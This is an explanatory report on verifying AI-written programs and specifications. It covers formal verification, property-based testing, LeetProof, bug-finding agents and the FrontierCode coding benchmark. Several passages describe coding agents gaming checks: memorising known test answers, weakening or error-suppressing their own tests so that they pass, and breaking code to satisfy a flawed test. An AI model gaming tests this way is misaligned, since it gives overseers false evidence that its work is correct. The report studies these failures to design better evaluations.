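Writing the specification was often harder than writing the program. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 Codex could solve, in Python, 153 of the 187 problems for which it had written a faulty specification. It also judged its own specifications unreliably, approving 49 of the 191 that compiled but failed a test.

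Tests only sample a specification's behaviour, so Wang and colleagues also tried to prove that generated specifications were equivalent to reference versions. They had five models write specifications and proofs for 762 existing Rust programs, under various workflows. Verus accepted 7,081 of the results that could be evaluated, and the team checked each of these for vacuity, ran a set of tests on it, and attempted the equivalence proof.

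Only 42.3% passed all three checks, but the rest were not necessarily wrong. About 29% of the accepted results failed only the attempt to prove two specifications equivalent, which may just mean that the solver couldn't find the proof. For about 24%, there was firmer evidence of an error, such as a specific input and output that the specification wrongly accepted or rejected.

Completely vacuous specifications were rare, at about 1.5%. A single missing requirement is easier to overlook. In one example, a program was supposed to return the shortest list in a collection. The generated specification required the right length but not that the list come from the collection. If the shortest list had one element, the specification would accept a list containing only 9, even if that list wasn't in the collection.

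When a comparison failed, the generated specification often appeared to demand more than the reference did, which can mean the reference is too weak. Wang and colleagues selected 61 suspicious references for review and judged 36 of them possibly defective. When they added a missing guarantee to one, 10 of the 11 generated specifications that had failed against it became equivalent to it. The references also determined which test cases counted as correct, so an error in a reference could affect the tests as well as the proofs.

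The verifier's acceptance rate is therefore a poor guide to which model writes the best specifications. In one workflow, Verus's acceptance rate was 24 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-Reasoner than for Llama 4 Maverick, but the two models' specifications matched the references about equally well. *SkillForge* (2026), a system for generating Dafny programs, reports separately how often its programs verify and how often they also match a reference implementation. Random testing has also exposed faulty specifications in the benchmarks VERINA and CLEVER.

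### Comparing the specification with the request

Tests and reference specifications both require someone to have already worked out the right answer. When there is only a request in English, a person or a model has to read the formal specification and decide whether it matches the request.

Amster and colleagues' tool, claimcheck, checks whether a specification matches the request in two steps. One model translates the specification into plain English without seeing the request, and another compares the translation with the request without seeing the specification. They separated the steps because they suspected that a model shown both texts would overlook omissions. After reading "sort a list", for example, it might interpret the specification as a description of sorting even if part of the requirement were missing.

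In one case, the request was to remove the first element of an array, but the contract specified removing the last. The first model described the contract accurately, and the second noticed that the contract specified the wrong end. A verifier using this contract would have accepted any program that removed the last element.

Amster and colleagues tested the tool on 3,234 pairs of requests and formal statements in four languages, including the proof assistants Isabelle and Rocq. They made many of the faulty pairs by changing a correct one. They also rewrote some correct statements without changing their meaning, so that a judge couldn't score well just by spotting edits. All 182 faulty Dafny contracts still verified. Each score below is the average of the share of good pairs the judge accepted and the share of faulty pairs it rejected.

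| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees both texts | 79.7% | 81.5% | 79.6% | 84.0% |
| Same, with a list of harmless rewrites and common errors | 83.2% | 85.3% | 83.0% | 88.9% |
| claimcheck | 87.9% | 91.3% | 88.0% | 93.1% |

Most of the gain came from rejecting fewer good specifications. On Lean, claimcheck caught 88.4% of the faulty statements, while the single model with the list caught 95.9%. Someone mainly worried about weak specifications might therefore prefer the simpler method for Lean. On Dafny, claimcheck also caught slightly more faults.

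The advantage may also disappear as models improve. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 91.4% and 94.8% when simply given both texts. When Amster and colleagues tested it in a version of claimcheck that also gave it the specification, its scores stayed within a percentage point of those with the list alone.

Planted errors may be easier to find than the ones models make. Most of the planted errors in Isabelle and Rocq reversed the meaning of a statement, which Amster and colleagues say is the easiest kind to catch. They also cite an earlier study, Mathesis, in which translating model-written, hand-labelled Lean statements back into English did worse than comparing the texts directly. Model judges can catch some weak specifications, but it is still uncertain how many they miss in ordinary use.

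### What Lean settled about the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture

Mathematical proofs raise the same problem, because a proof checker verifies that a proof is valid but not that the theorem is the one people wanted. A recent case shows this difference unusually clearly. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer reads of that data than an ordinary computer needs. They reduced this to a statement about polynomials, which are formulas built by adding and multiplying variables.

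Each variable in the polynomial is a bit of the data, either 0 or 1, and the polynomial's value is between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is how much the value changes, on average, when that bit flips. The conjecture is that if the value varies enough, at least one bit must have substantial influence. The size of that influence depends on the variance and on the polynomial's degree (the largest number of variables multiplied together), but not on the number of bits. If this is true, an ordinary computer can read influential bits one at a time until it can predict the quantum computer's answer.

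In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the company's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run and that Lean accepted it. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (Swayne, 2026) reports that the Lean version includes both the main theorem and a formal statement of the original conjecture.

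Lean's kernel determined whether each step followed from the ones before. This is valuable because people make mistakes about long proofs. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) recalls blogging in 2019 about an attempted proof that turned out to be wrong.

The kernel couldn't check whether the formal statement matched the original conjecture. Suppose the Lean version had mistakenly allowed the required influence to shrink as the number of bits grows. That version is much easier to prove. It follows from a standard inequality, because some bit always has an influence of at least the variance divided by the number of bits. Lean would still have accepted the proof. To rule this out, a person has to compare the formal definitions with the original conjecture, which is much less work than checking the whole proof.

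People also had to understand the argument. Aaronson gives two reasons for believing the proof. It has a Lean certificate, and experts have gone through it and understood it. He had not yet understood it himself. Four researchers who had proved a special case in August studied the full proof and wrote an explanation for other experts. A Lean certificate doesn't identify the proof's main idea or show where else that idea might be useful.

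People can also misread a certified result. Aaronson criticises a widely shared post that declared the dream of quantum supremacy dead. The theorem only limits how often a computer must read its data to answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs. It doesn't affect Shor's quantum algorithm for factoring large numbers, which relies on a repeating pattern.

### What a proof leaves out

The specification of the summing program doesn't limit its running time. The loop takes n steps, so it would run for years if n were large enough, while a program that used the formula directly would finish almost at once. Both meet the specification. Dafny proved that the loop eventually stops, but it didn't prove how long that would take.

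This gap appears in practice too. *AxDafny* translated its 52 verified solutions into Python and ran them on the contest's own tests. Only 6 passed, while 44 ran out of time and 2 ran out of memory. None failed by returning a wrong answer. The verifier had accepted all 52 because it checked only correctness. Python is slow, which may account for some of the timeouts.

Timing can also be a security problem. Suppose a login program compares passwords one character at a time and stops at the first difference. It accepts only the right password, so it meets the obvious specification. But an attacker who measures the delay can work out how many characters were correct and guess the rest one by one. A specification could forbid this leak if its author thought of it and the verification language could express how long each step takes.

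Proofs usually also assume that the compiler translates the program correctly and that the processor and memory work as they should. Sometimes the proof doesn't cover the running program. Tan describes how Amazon verified Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. The specification is in Lean and the production software is in Rust, so the link between the proof and the software customers use depends on extensive tests that check that the two agree.

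Usability is even harder to specify. A specification can define the exact wording of a login program's error message, but it can't establish that the message helps a confused user.

Program size is another limit. Most of the vericoding tasks have solutions of under 100 lines, and Tan's early results on proofs for a real cryptography library were weak. The tasks that coding agents usually receive also lack a formal specification. A typical GitHub issue describes a problem in a few paragraphs of English, and somebody has to turn it into precise statements about what the program should do before anything can be proved.

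## LeetProof: property-based testing of programs and specifications

Property-based testing checks a precise statement about a program, called a property, on many random inputs. This makes the property useful even if nobody proves it. A property can cover just part of what a program should do, so it is usually easier to write than a full specification. LeetProof, a system that writes verified programs, also uses this method to test specifications before it writes any code.

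### How property-based testing works

Koen Claessen and John Hughes introduced property-based testing in 2000 with QuickCheck, a tool for the language Haskell. Hypothesis is the best-known version for Python. The programmer writes a property and a generator, which produces random inputs of the right kind. The tool runs the program on 100 of these inputs by default and stops if the property fails.

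Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PBT-Bench*, give the example of a sorting function with a small mistake. This is a lightly adapted version:

```
def quicksort(xs):
    if not xs: return []
    p = xs[0]
    smaller = [x for x in xs[1:] if x < p]
    larger = [x for x in xs[1:] if x > p]
    return quicksort(smaller) + [p] + quicksort(larger)

@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_sort(xs):
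    ys = quicksort(xs)
    assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(ys, ys[1:]))
    assert Counter(ys) == Counter(xs)
```

The `@given` line makes Hypothesis generate lists of integers. The first `assert` checks that the output is in order, and the second checks that each value occurs as often in the output as in the input. The function drops duplicates of `p`, so it turns 7, −2, 41, 7 into −2, 7, 41. That output is in order, so only the second check fails.

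Hypothesis then shrinks the failing input. It removes elements and makes the numbers smaller as long as the test still fails, and ends with the list 0, 0. The simpler input makes the cause easier to see. *QuickerCheck* (2024) describes shrinking as a greedy search, so the result may not be the smallest failing input.

The two checks above are conditions on a single output. Other common properties compare outputs with each other or with the input.

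| Kind of property | General form | For a sorting function |
|---|---|---|
| Round trip | Undoing an operation restores the original | None, because sorting discards the original order |
| Invariance | A change that shouldn't matter leaves the output the same | Shuffling the list first gives the same result |
| Agreement with a reference | A fast program matches a slow, simple one | The result matches a program that repeatedly picks out the smallest remaining value |

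The faulty quicksort passes the invariance test because it loses duplicates no matter how the list is shuffled. Comparing it with the slow program would expose the mistake. Someone has to write that slow program, but it can be simple enough to check by eye because its speed doesn't matter.

### The chance of catching a fault

Suppose a fault affects a share q of the inputs that the generator produces. One random input misses it with probability 1 − q, and N independent inputs all miss it with probability (1 − q)^N. The chance of catching it is therefore

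1 − (1 − q)^N.

| Share of inputs affected | 100 inputs | 1,000 inputs | 1,000,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 63% |

If a fault affects a fraction q of inputs, random testing needs about 3/q inputs to catch it with 95% probability, or about three million for a fault that affects one input in a million. At 95% confidence, a program that passes 1,000 random tests may still fail on up to about 0.3% of inputs.

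The share q depends on the generator, so a better generator can make a rare fault common. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault in PostgreSQL that appeared when two rows tied in the sort order. The test, written by an AI agent, drew sort values from five numbers and an empty value, so ties were frequent. If it had drawn them evenly from all 32-bit integers, two given rows would have tied about once in four billion draws.

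Writing such a generator requires some idea of where faults might be. Jing and colleagues planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries, choosing bugs that ordinary random inputs would almost never trigger. Agents had to work out from the documentation which properties to test and which inputs to generate. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 83% of the bugs, and the newer Claude Opus 4.8 found 81%. In a sample of the misses, 31% of the tests discarded the inputs that would have triggered the bug, and another 31% generated values from the wrong range.

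Random inputs are very good at catching an agent that cheats by storing the answers to the known tests and returning nonsense for everything else, because almost any new input will expose it. But random inputs are nearly useless against a program that behaves correctly except on an input its author chose. For example, a login program might accept a secret master password of twelve lower-case letters. There are about 95 quadrillion such passwords, so a million random guesses would have about a one in 95 billion chance of finding it. Someone reading the code could notice the extra branch immediately.

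### LeetProof's three checks

*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kafle and colleagues, 2026) presents LeetProof, which starts from a task in plain English. A language model first writes a formal specification in Lean, along with about ten examples of inputs and expected outputs. A model judge reviews the specification, and then LeetProof tests it on the examples. A model writes the program only after these checks, and a proof comes last.

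One task is to decide whether a list of numbers is a sorted list that has been rotated, with some elements moved from the front to the end. For 3, 4, 5, 1, 2 the answer is true. In a draft specification, the precondition required the list to have more than one element, and the postcondition was that if the result is true, the list is sorted and rotated. In one example, the input was 1, 2, 3 and the expected output was true, since rotating by zero places counts.

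| Check | On this example | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The precondition allows the input | The list has three elements | Pass |
| The postcondition accepts the expected output | The result is true, and the list is sorted | Pass |
| The postcondition rejects every other output | The only other output is false, and the postcondition accepts it | Fail |

In logic, an "if … then" statement counts as true whenever its first half is false, so the draft required nothing of a program that returned false. A program that always returned false would have met the specification, and Lean would have accepted a proof that it did. Requiring the result to be true if and only if the list is sorted and rotated fixes this, because the program can then return false only when the list is not sorted and rotated.

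The draft's precondition was wrong too, because the task also allows lists with one element or none. The first check missed this because the example had three elements. A single-element list would have failed the precondition.

When there are many possible outputs, LeetProof tries random ones and then small changes to the expected output, such as altering a number or deleting an element. This would expose the weak sorting specification described earlier, which required only that the output be in order. For example, deleting an element from the expected output 1, 2, 3 gives 1, 2, which the specification would wrongly accept because it is also in order.

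The same checks would find two opposite faults in an example from *Spec-Harness* (2026), in which a model wrote a specification for a method that swaps the case of a letter and leaves any other character unchanged. The specification passed formal verification, but its precondition excludes valid inputs such as "+", so the first check would fail on that input. Its postcondition accepts any capital letter as the output for "b", which the third check could find by trying "C" in place of "B".

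The third check assumes that each input has only one right output. Many open-ended tasks have several, so the check would reject a good specification for them. Feng and colleagues found a related problem in two of LeetProof's own specifications, which added rules that were not part of the task, such as how to break ties.

### Defects in VERINA and CLEVER

Feng and colleagues also ran the three checks on the human-written reference specifications in two benchmarks for verified programming, using the benchmarks' own examples. They found 16 defects among the 189 problems in *VERINA* (2025) and 18 among the 161 in *CLEVER* (2025), or about 10% overall. In 28 of the 34 cases, the postcondition was too weak. One of the CLEVER defects was in a reference program rather than a specification. The benchmarks' makers acknowledged 33 of the defects, and the other was still under review.

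Random testing alone found 13 of the VERINA defects in nine minutes on a laptop. Feng and colleagues found the other three by comparing specifications with the help of Aristotle, an AI system that writes Lean proofs. The comparison took about eight hours.

The 10% turned out to be a minimum. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had agents write their own specification for each CLEVER problem and try to prove it equivalent to the reference. When an agent failed, it had to explain which specification was wrong. They found faults in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, and the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding.

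In 15 of the 80, the specification used "and" where it needed "if … then". For instance, "if the list is not empty, the result is its largest element" might become "the list is not empty and the result is its largest element". No result can satisfy the second version when the list is empty. Another 12 grouped the logical operators wrongly, and 21 were based on a misinterpretation of the description.

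Language models found more than four times as many defects as random testing, probably in part because LeetProof's first two checks use only the supplied examples. If no example contains an empty list, for example, these checks can't reveal that a specification rejects every answer for an empty list. Attempting a proof didn't reliably reveal the defects either, since Claude Opus 4.6 wrote programs and proofs that Lean accepted for 34 of the flawed references.

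### How much testing added to the model judge

Feng and colleagues compared 188 of LeetProof's own specifications with VERINA's references and found that most were good. Aristotle proved 150 equivalent, and the researchers judged another 33 correct or defensible, including the 16 where the reference was faulty. Two were stricter than the task required, and three were wrong.

The model judge had passed seven faulty specifications. Random testing caught two of them, leaving these five, an improvement of only about one percentage point. Two out of seven is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 4% to 71%, so it is weak evidence of how much testing adds to a judge.

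The three wrong specifications all rejected correct answers in unusual cases that the examples didn't include. Testing more random outputs would not have helped, because catching these errors required an input from those cases with a known right answer. The model also wrote the examples, so if it misinterprets a task, the specification and examples can both be wrong and still agree with each other.

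There is better evidence that random testing is useful for the programs. Before the final proof stage, LeetProof runs each program on random inputs. It also tries to prove the conditions on the loop invariants automatically, then searches at random for counterexamples to those it couldn't prove. On 50 LeetCode problems, 46 programs passed the system's checks. LeetProof proved 28 of them correct on a budget of $5 per problem, and Aristotle later proved the other 18, so none of the programs that passed violated its specification. The problems were of easy to medium difficulty, though, and a model judge had also reviewed the programs.

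### Agents that look for properties in existing code

Most software has no formal specification, but its documentation often implies properties the code should satisfy. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that reads a Python package, infers such properties and tests them with Hypothesis. If a test fails, the agent decides whether the fault is in the code or the test. Running on Claude Opus 4.1, the agent produced 984 bug reports for 100 popular packages.

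One bug was in NumPy, a widely used numerical library. Its function for drawing random numbers from the Wald distribution sometimes returned negative numbers, which the distribution doesn't contain. Another bug was in a function that splits a dictionary into chunks. Joining the chunks should restore the original dictionary, but the function kept returning the first chunk.

Maaz and colleagues reviewed 50 of the reports and judged 56% valid and 32% worth sending to the maintainers. The sample excluded the fifth of the reports that a model ranked lowest, so the share of valid reports across all 984 may be lower. In a later ranking, the model gave 21 reports full marks, and 18 of those were valid. Each report cost $5.56, so at the 56% rate a valid bug cost about $10 to find, not counting the reviewers' time.

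Naziri and colleagues ran the same agent with a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on ten programs that included PostgreSQL, the remote-login tool OpenSSH and the compiler Clang. Of 30 test failures chosen at random, nine were real bugs. In a separate search, another agent removed false alarms, and the researchers read and reproduced each remaining bug before reporting it. They reported 180 bugs, of which maintainers had confirmed 109 and rejected three, and the rest were pending. Other people had independently reported 44 of the confirmed bugs, so 65 were new.

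A failed property test is therefore strong evidence of a bug only if the property is right. If a model wrote the property and nobody has reviewed the failure, the code may well be correct. Property tests can still find bugs that the crash tests used for security patches would miss. Of the 180 reported bugs, 156 produced wrong results, and only 24 made a program crash, hang or stop with an error.

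### Properties as feedback for a model writing code

Properties can also guide a model while it writes a program. *PGS* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses one model to write code and another to test it. In each round, the tester writes five properties and 64 inputs. PGS discards any property that contradicts one of the task's known examples. If the program breaks a remaining property, the first model receives that property and the shortest failing input, then tries again, up to five times.

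With Claude Sonnet 4, this raised the success rate on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, from 63.1% to 75.5%, compared with 72.8% for the best rival method tested. On CodeContests, a harder set, the rate rose from 42.1% to 55.9%, compared with 49.9% for the best rival. These models are from 2025 or earlier, so the gains could differ for current ones.

The approach relies on checking being easier than solving. He et al. compared checking and solving on 100 LiveCodeBench problems with a version of DeepSeek-R1. The model solved 32% of the hard problems, but its checks were accurate on 76% of them, or 88% after filtering out contradictory properties.

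Even so, the properties missed many errors. In one set of first attempts, 25.3% of the programs gave wrong answers. The properties exposed about half of those, and only the hidden tests caught the rest. The filter can't fix this because it removes only properties that are too strict, and a property that is too weak never contradicts a correct example.

### When the property is wrong

Weak properties are easy to write by accident. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, a blog post by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues about their agent, illustrates the method with a sorting test that checks only the order. This test has the same gap as the weak sorting specification.

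An agent can also weaken a test while trying to repair it. In one of Naziri and colleagues' runs, the agent found and reported a failure in the machine-learning library PyTorch, but its final test no longer generated the inputs that caused the failure. In a case from the blog post, a test passed only because the agent had wrapped it in code that suppressed errors. The agent noticed this on review, removed the wrapper and found a bug. If an agent's own property tests count towards its grade, somebody else needs to check what they test and which inputs they leave out.

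The source of a property also matters. Naziri and colleagues traced 78% of their agent's properties to documentation and 14% to the code. A property inferred from code can reproduce the code's mistakes. This is a particular risk with new AI-written code, where the same model may also have written the documentation. The user's request is a more independent source, though it is often vague.

A property that is too strict makes correct code fail the test, and an agent told to make the test pass would then break the code. Maaz and colleagues' agent assumed that a date library's `easter` function should always return a Sunday, and found years in which it didn't. The maintainers replied that this was intended. For the older Julian calendar, the function returns a Julian date, which may not fall on a Sunday when read as a modern date.

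People don't always agree on such cases either. Two of the researchers independently judged the 50 sampled reports, but their agreement was low (kappa = 0.31) and they had to discuss their disagreements to reach a verdict. Hypothesis can show which date a function returned, but the maintainers had to decide whether that date was a mistake.

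## FrontierCode: tests, rules and a model reviewer in one grade

Maintainers could settle many disputes about what counts as a mistake by writing down what they would accept before the code arrives. In June 2026 Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, released a benchmark built on this idea. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 developers built the tasks from projects they maintain and wrote the grading criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task. The criteria should show whether a maintainer would merge a patch, whereas METR had to ask maintainers about each patch individually.

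The task descriptions are deliberately short, about a third the length of SWE-Bench Pro's. The agent also gets the project's general guidelines on testing and style, and has to work out the rest from the code.

### Six kinds of grader

| Grader | What happens | Deterministic? |
|---|---|---|
| Injected tests | The maintainer's tests run inside the project, and all must pass | Yes |
| Commands | Build, lint and regression commands must finish without an error | Yes |
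| Reversed tests | The agent's own tests run on the unfixed code and must fail | Yes |
| Scope limits | The patch must stay within the allowed files and size | Yes, apart from an optional model check on where in a file the changes fall |
| Adapted tests | A model edits the tests to fit the agent's code, and then they run | Partly |
| Quality review | A model grades the patch against written instructions, and the grade must reach a set level | No |

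Lu and colleagues use deterministic checks for correctness where they can and leave "soft qualities" such as readability to a model. This follows the usual advice, but three of their graders are less common.

Reversed tests run an agent's tests on the old code to catch any that pass whatever the code does. A useful test for a bug should fail while the bug is still there. This check is weak on its own, though. If the task is to add a function, any test that calls the function will fail on the old code because the function doesn't exist yet, even if the test doesn't verify the result.

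Scope limits catch an agent that edits unrelated files or rewrites more than it needs to. They take little compute and their results are hard to dispute, but the maintainer has to guess in advance how much any good solution might need to change.

Adapted tests address the fault in the pylint task, whose tests rejected every solution without a function called `get_annotation`. Cognition's tool, mutagent, has a language model change such details in the tests to match the agent's code, and the tests then run as normal. This should reduce false negatives, but the model may change too much. For example, if it replaces an expected error message with whatever the agent wrote, the test will accept even an unhelpful message. Mutagent can also edit the application code instead of the tests, in which case the tests no longer run on exactly what the agent submitted.

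### Blocking criteria and the score

Each criterion is either blocking or non-blocking. A maintainer would refuse a patch that failed a blocking criterion, but might still merge one that failed a non-blocking criterion, such as a preference about style. Every criterion also has a weight. A patch that meets all the blocking criteria gets

score = weight of the criteria it meets / total weight of all the criteria,

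and any other patch gets zero. Suppose a task has these five criteria, with invented weights:

| Criterion | Weight | Blocking? | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the injected tests | 4 | Yes | Met | Met |
| Builds and breaks nothing | 2 | Yes | Met | Met |
| Changes only the allowed files | 1 | Yes | Met | Not met |
| Uses clear names | 2 | No | Not met | Met |
| Follows the project's style for errors | 1 | No | Met | Met |
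| **Score** | | | **80%** | **0%** |

Patch B meets criteria worth 9 of the 10 points but scores 0% because it fails a blocking criterion. Patch A meets criteria worth 8 points and scores 80%.

Cognition runs each model five times per task and averages the scores. An attempt that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, so a model's average score can't be higher than its pass rate and is usually lower. For example, if three attempts scored 80% and two scored zero, the average would be 48%, although 60% of the attempts passed. A score of 34% means that at least 34% of the attempts met every blocking criterion.

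### Two patches that print the same warning

One task comes from jsonschema, a command-line tool written in C++. The agent has to add a function called `LOG_WARNING`, which prints a warning to standard error (the channel for error messages), and use it for every warning in the program. Some warnings run over several lines. This version, with invented messages, is acceptable:

```
LOG_WARNING() << "This file has no schema.\n"
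              << "The default will apply.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote something like this instead:

```
LOG_WARNING() << "This file has no schema.\n";
std::cerr << "The default will apply.\n";
```

`std::cerr` is the C++ name for standard error, so both versions print the same text in the same place, and a test of the program's output would give both the same result. But the second version fails a blocking criterion because it works only as long as `LOG_WARNING` writes to standard error. If a maintainer later sent warnings to a log file, the first line of this message would go to the file and the second would still appear on the screen.

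Once somebody has noticed this problem, a deterministic check for it is easy to write. The check could temporarily redirect `LOG_WARNING` and test whether any part of a warning still reached standard error. But it couldn't determine whether the difference matters enough to refuse the patch.

The refusal is defensible but severe. A maintainer would probably ask for the change in a comment, and an agent could make it in seconds. On FrontierCode the patch scores zero, the same as one that doesn't compile. The instructions also didn't clearly rule out the second version. They required the function for every warning, and a reader could reasonably take the later lines as part of a warning that has already used it.

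This makes it harder to say what counts as an unfair grader. In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI treated a requirement as a defect if the prompt left it out and a reader couldn't reasonably infer it. FrontierCode omits requirements on purpose to test whether an agent can infer them. Some of these inferences are plainly fair to expect. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which describes a later version of the benchmark, gives the example of a prompt that identifies a bug in one part of the code when the same bug exists in a similar part. A careful programmer would look for the second instance and fix it. The warning example is closer to a matter of taste, so the fairness of its grade depends on how typical the maintainer's taste is.

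### How Cognition tests the criteria

Lu and colleagues look for bad criteria before they grade any model. A task's author first acts as a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to pass with a wrong or incomplete patch, which would show that the criteria are too weak. The author then writes a valid patch that differs from the reference solution, and if it fails, the criteria are too strict. The coding agent Devin also looks for ways to cheat.

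The author must also write four solutions of different quality, aiming for scores spread between 0 and 100%. This especially checks the non-blocking criteria, because two correct patches can deserve different scores. Another engineer and a Cognition researcher then review the task, and most tasks go back for changes at least once. Researchers also solve a random sample of the tasks themselves to see whether the instructions are clear and the grading is fair.

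SWE-bench's automatic validation never tries an alternative solution, so it can't expose a test like pylint's. Cognition's procedure can, but an author who believes only one design is acceptable may not think to write an alternative, and there may be many more alternatives than anyone tries.

### First results and the October version

In the first results, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on the hardest 50 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 4.7%. The smaller sets are contained in the larger ones, so these scores imply that Opus 4.8 scored about 55% on the middle 50 tasks and 87% on the easiest 50. These two figures are approximate because Cognition reports each model's score at its best reasoning-effort setting, which may differ between sets. Since scores vary so much with difficulty, anyone quoting a FrontierCode score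 needs to say which set it comes from.

Cognition has since revised the benchmark twice. Version 1.1 kept the 100- and 150-task sets and addressed the risk that agents look up solutions to public projects. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page, agents may use the internet, but a run scores zero if Cognition flags it for consulting a source that contains the solution. Version 2.0 followed on 27 October 2026. It draws on 55% more projects and has 43% more blocking criteria, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines than those of version 1.1.

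| Model | Score on version 1.1 | Fall in percentage points | Score on version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 9.1 | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 10.5 | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 26.1 | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 19.0 | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 21.2 | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 22.7 | 24.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 26.5 | 17.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 24.6 | 19.3% |

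The eight models' scores were within 11 percentage points on version 1.1 and are spread over 28 points on version 2.0. The new version therefore separates the models better, though a wider spread doesn't show that it ranks them correctly. Scores fell partly because the tasks are larger and partly because the grading is stricter, with more blocking criteria that can reduce a score to zero.

### The 81% claim and the private tasks

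Lu and colleagues give two versions of their claim that FrontierCode is more accurate than earlier benchmarks. In one place they say that its false positive rate is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, and in another that it makes 81% fewer misclassifications of all kinds than "other leading benchmarks".

These are very different claims. Datacurve estimates that 8.5% of SWE-Bench Pro's verdicts were false positives and 24% were false negatives, so 32.5% were wrong. Removing 81% of only the false positives would lower that share to 25.6%, a reduction of about a fifth, while removing 81% of all errors would lower it to 6.2%.

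Either figure also depends on who decided which verdicts were wrong, and Lu and colleagues say only that they analysed agents' runs. A benchmark can look very accurate if its own criteria define what counts as an error. Lu and colleagues define a false negative as rejecting a correct solution. On the warning task, Opus 4.8's zero is a false negative if the patch is judged by the program's behaviour, but the right grade if it is judged by the maintainer's standard for merging.

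Outsiders can't check FrontierCode's criteria, because Cognition keeps the tasks private. It has a good reason to, since many models had memorised SWE-bench's solutions. But OpenAI and Datacurve could find the faults in SWE-Bench Pro only because they could read its tasks and tests. Cognition offers to evaluate other companies' models, but that doesn't let those companies audit the criteria. The FrontierCode scores that Epoch AI lists come from Cognition's leaderboard, so they aren't independent confirmation.

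Cognition also competes with some of the companies it grades. Epoch AI notes that the models run inside various agent programs, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin, so a score reflects the program as well as the model. The results show no clear sign of favouritism. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models lead, and SWE-2, which appears to be Cognition's own, fell from third of the eight models on version 1.1 to sixth on version 2.0.

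A more serious gap is the lack of a human baseline. In METR's baseline, maintainers accepted only 68% of patches that had already been merged, but Cognition reports no comparable figure for programmers who hadn't seen FrontierCode's criteria. One reason to want such a figure is that the reference solution differs from the change the project actually merged in 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, up from 60% in the first version. Cognition explains that its reviews often found unhandled edge cases in the merged code, and in one case an agent found a security vulnerability that the project's maintainers hadn't known about. Correcting these problems is sensible, but it suggests that some of the merged patches would fail FrontierCode's criteria. If so, the benchmark sets a higher standard than "a maintainer would merge this".

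### How well models predict developers' preferences

The quality review is the part of FrontierCode most open to doubt, because a language model makes the decision. Lu and colleagues don't report how often the model's grades match a maintainer's. Other researchers have tested model judges on similar questions and found that they performed poorly.

Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) presented a framework called TRACE in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They collected cases in which a developer had chosen between two models' code during ordinary work, about 500 for each of three tasks: completing a line or block as the developer types, editing selected code on instruction, and answering a programming question in a chat. Thirteen judges tried to predict the developer's choice, and each saw every pair once in each order.

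They report that the best judges did only 6 to 18 percentage points better than chance (50%). That result excludes every pair on which a judge changed its verdict when the order changed. The table shows the judge with the best result for each kind of work, and how that result changes when the excluded pairs are counted.

| Kind of work | Best judge | Correct, leaving out reversed verdicts | Correct, out of all pairs | People |
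|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.1% | 55.6% | 83.3% |
| Editing | Skywork Critic | 56.1% | 32.0% | 66.7% |
| Chat | Atla Selene 1 | 67.4% | 24.4% | 70.0% |

The figures for all pairs seem to count a reversed verdict as wrong, which lowers the chance level to 25%, the rate at which coin tosses would be right in both orders. On chat, Atla Selene 1 did no better than that. Its two figures imply that it gave the same usable verdict in both orders on only about 36% of pairs. The judges' prompts included an instruction not to let the order influence them.

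The last column shows how often a majority of human annotators agreed with the developer's choice. It covers only 30 pairs for each kind of work, so the true rate behind the 66.7% could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 80%. Even so, people clearly can't predict another developer's preference perfectly, and a judge that reached 70% on chat would do about as well as the annotators did.

To find out what the judges got wrong, Mittal and colleagues had another model note which answer in each pair was better on criteria such as clarity or error handling. They used logistic regression to estimate how much each criterion affected the developers' choices and each judge's. In chat, judges preferred longer explanations of the code, while developers preferred shorter ones. The odds ratio for having the better explanation was about 1.4 times as large for GPT-5 as for developers. The judges also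 gave too little weight to whether an answer suited the developer's particular problem. In completion, they gave too much weight to whether the code matched the expected logic and too little to whether it was clear.

One completion was for a function that works with daily stock prices. The first version handled every day in the same loop, and the second set the first day's result on a separate line. Five of the eight judges that gave a consistent verdict chose the first, perhaps because it was more compact. The developer chose the second, which made the starting value explicit.

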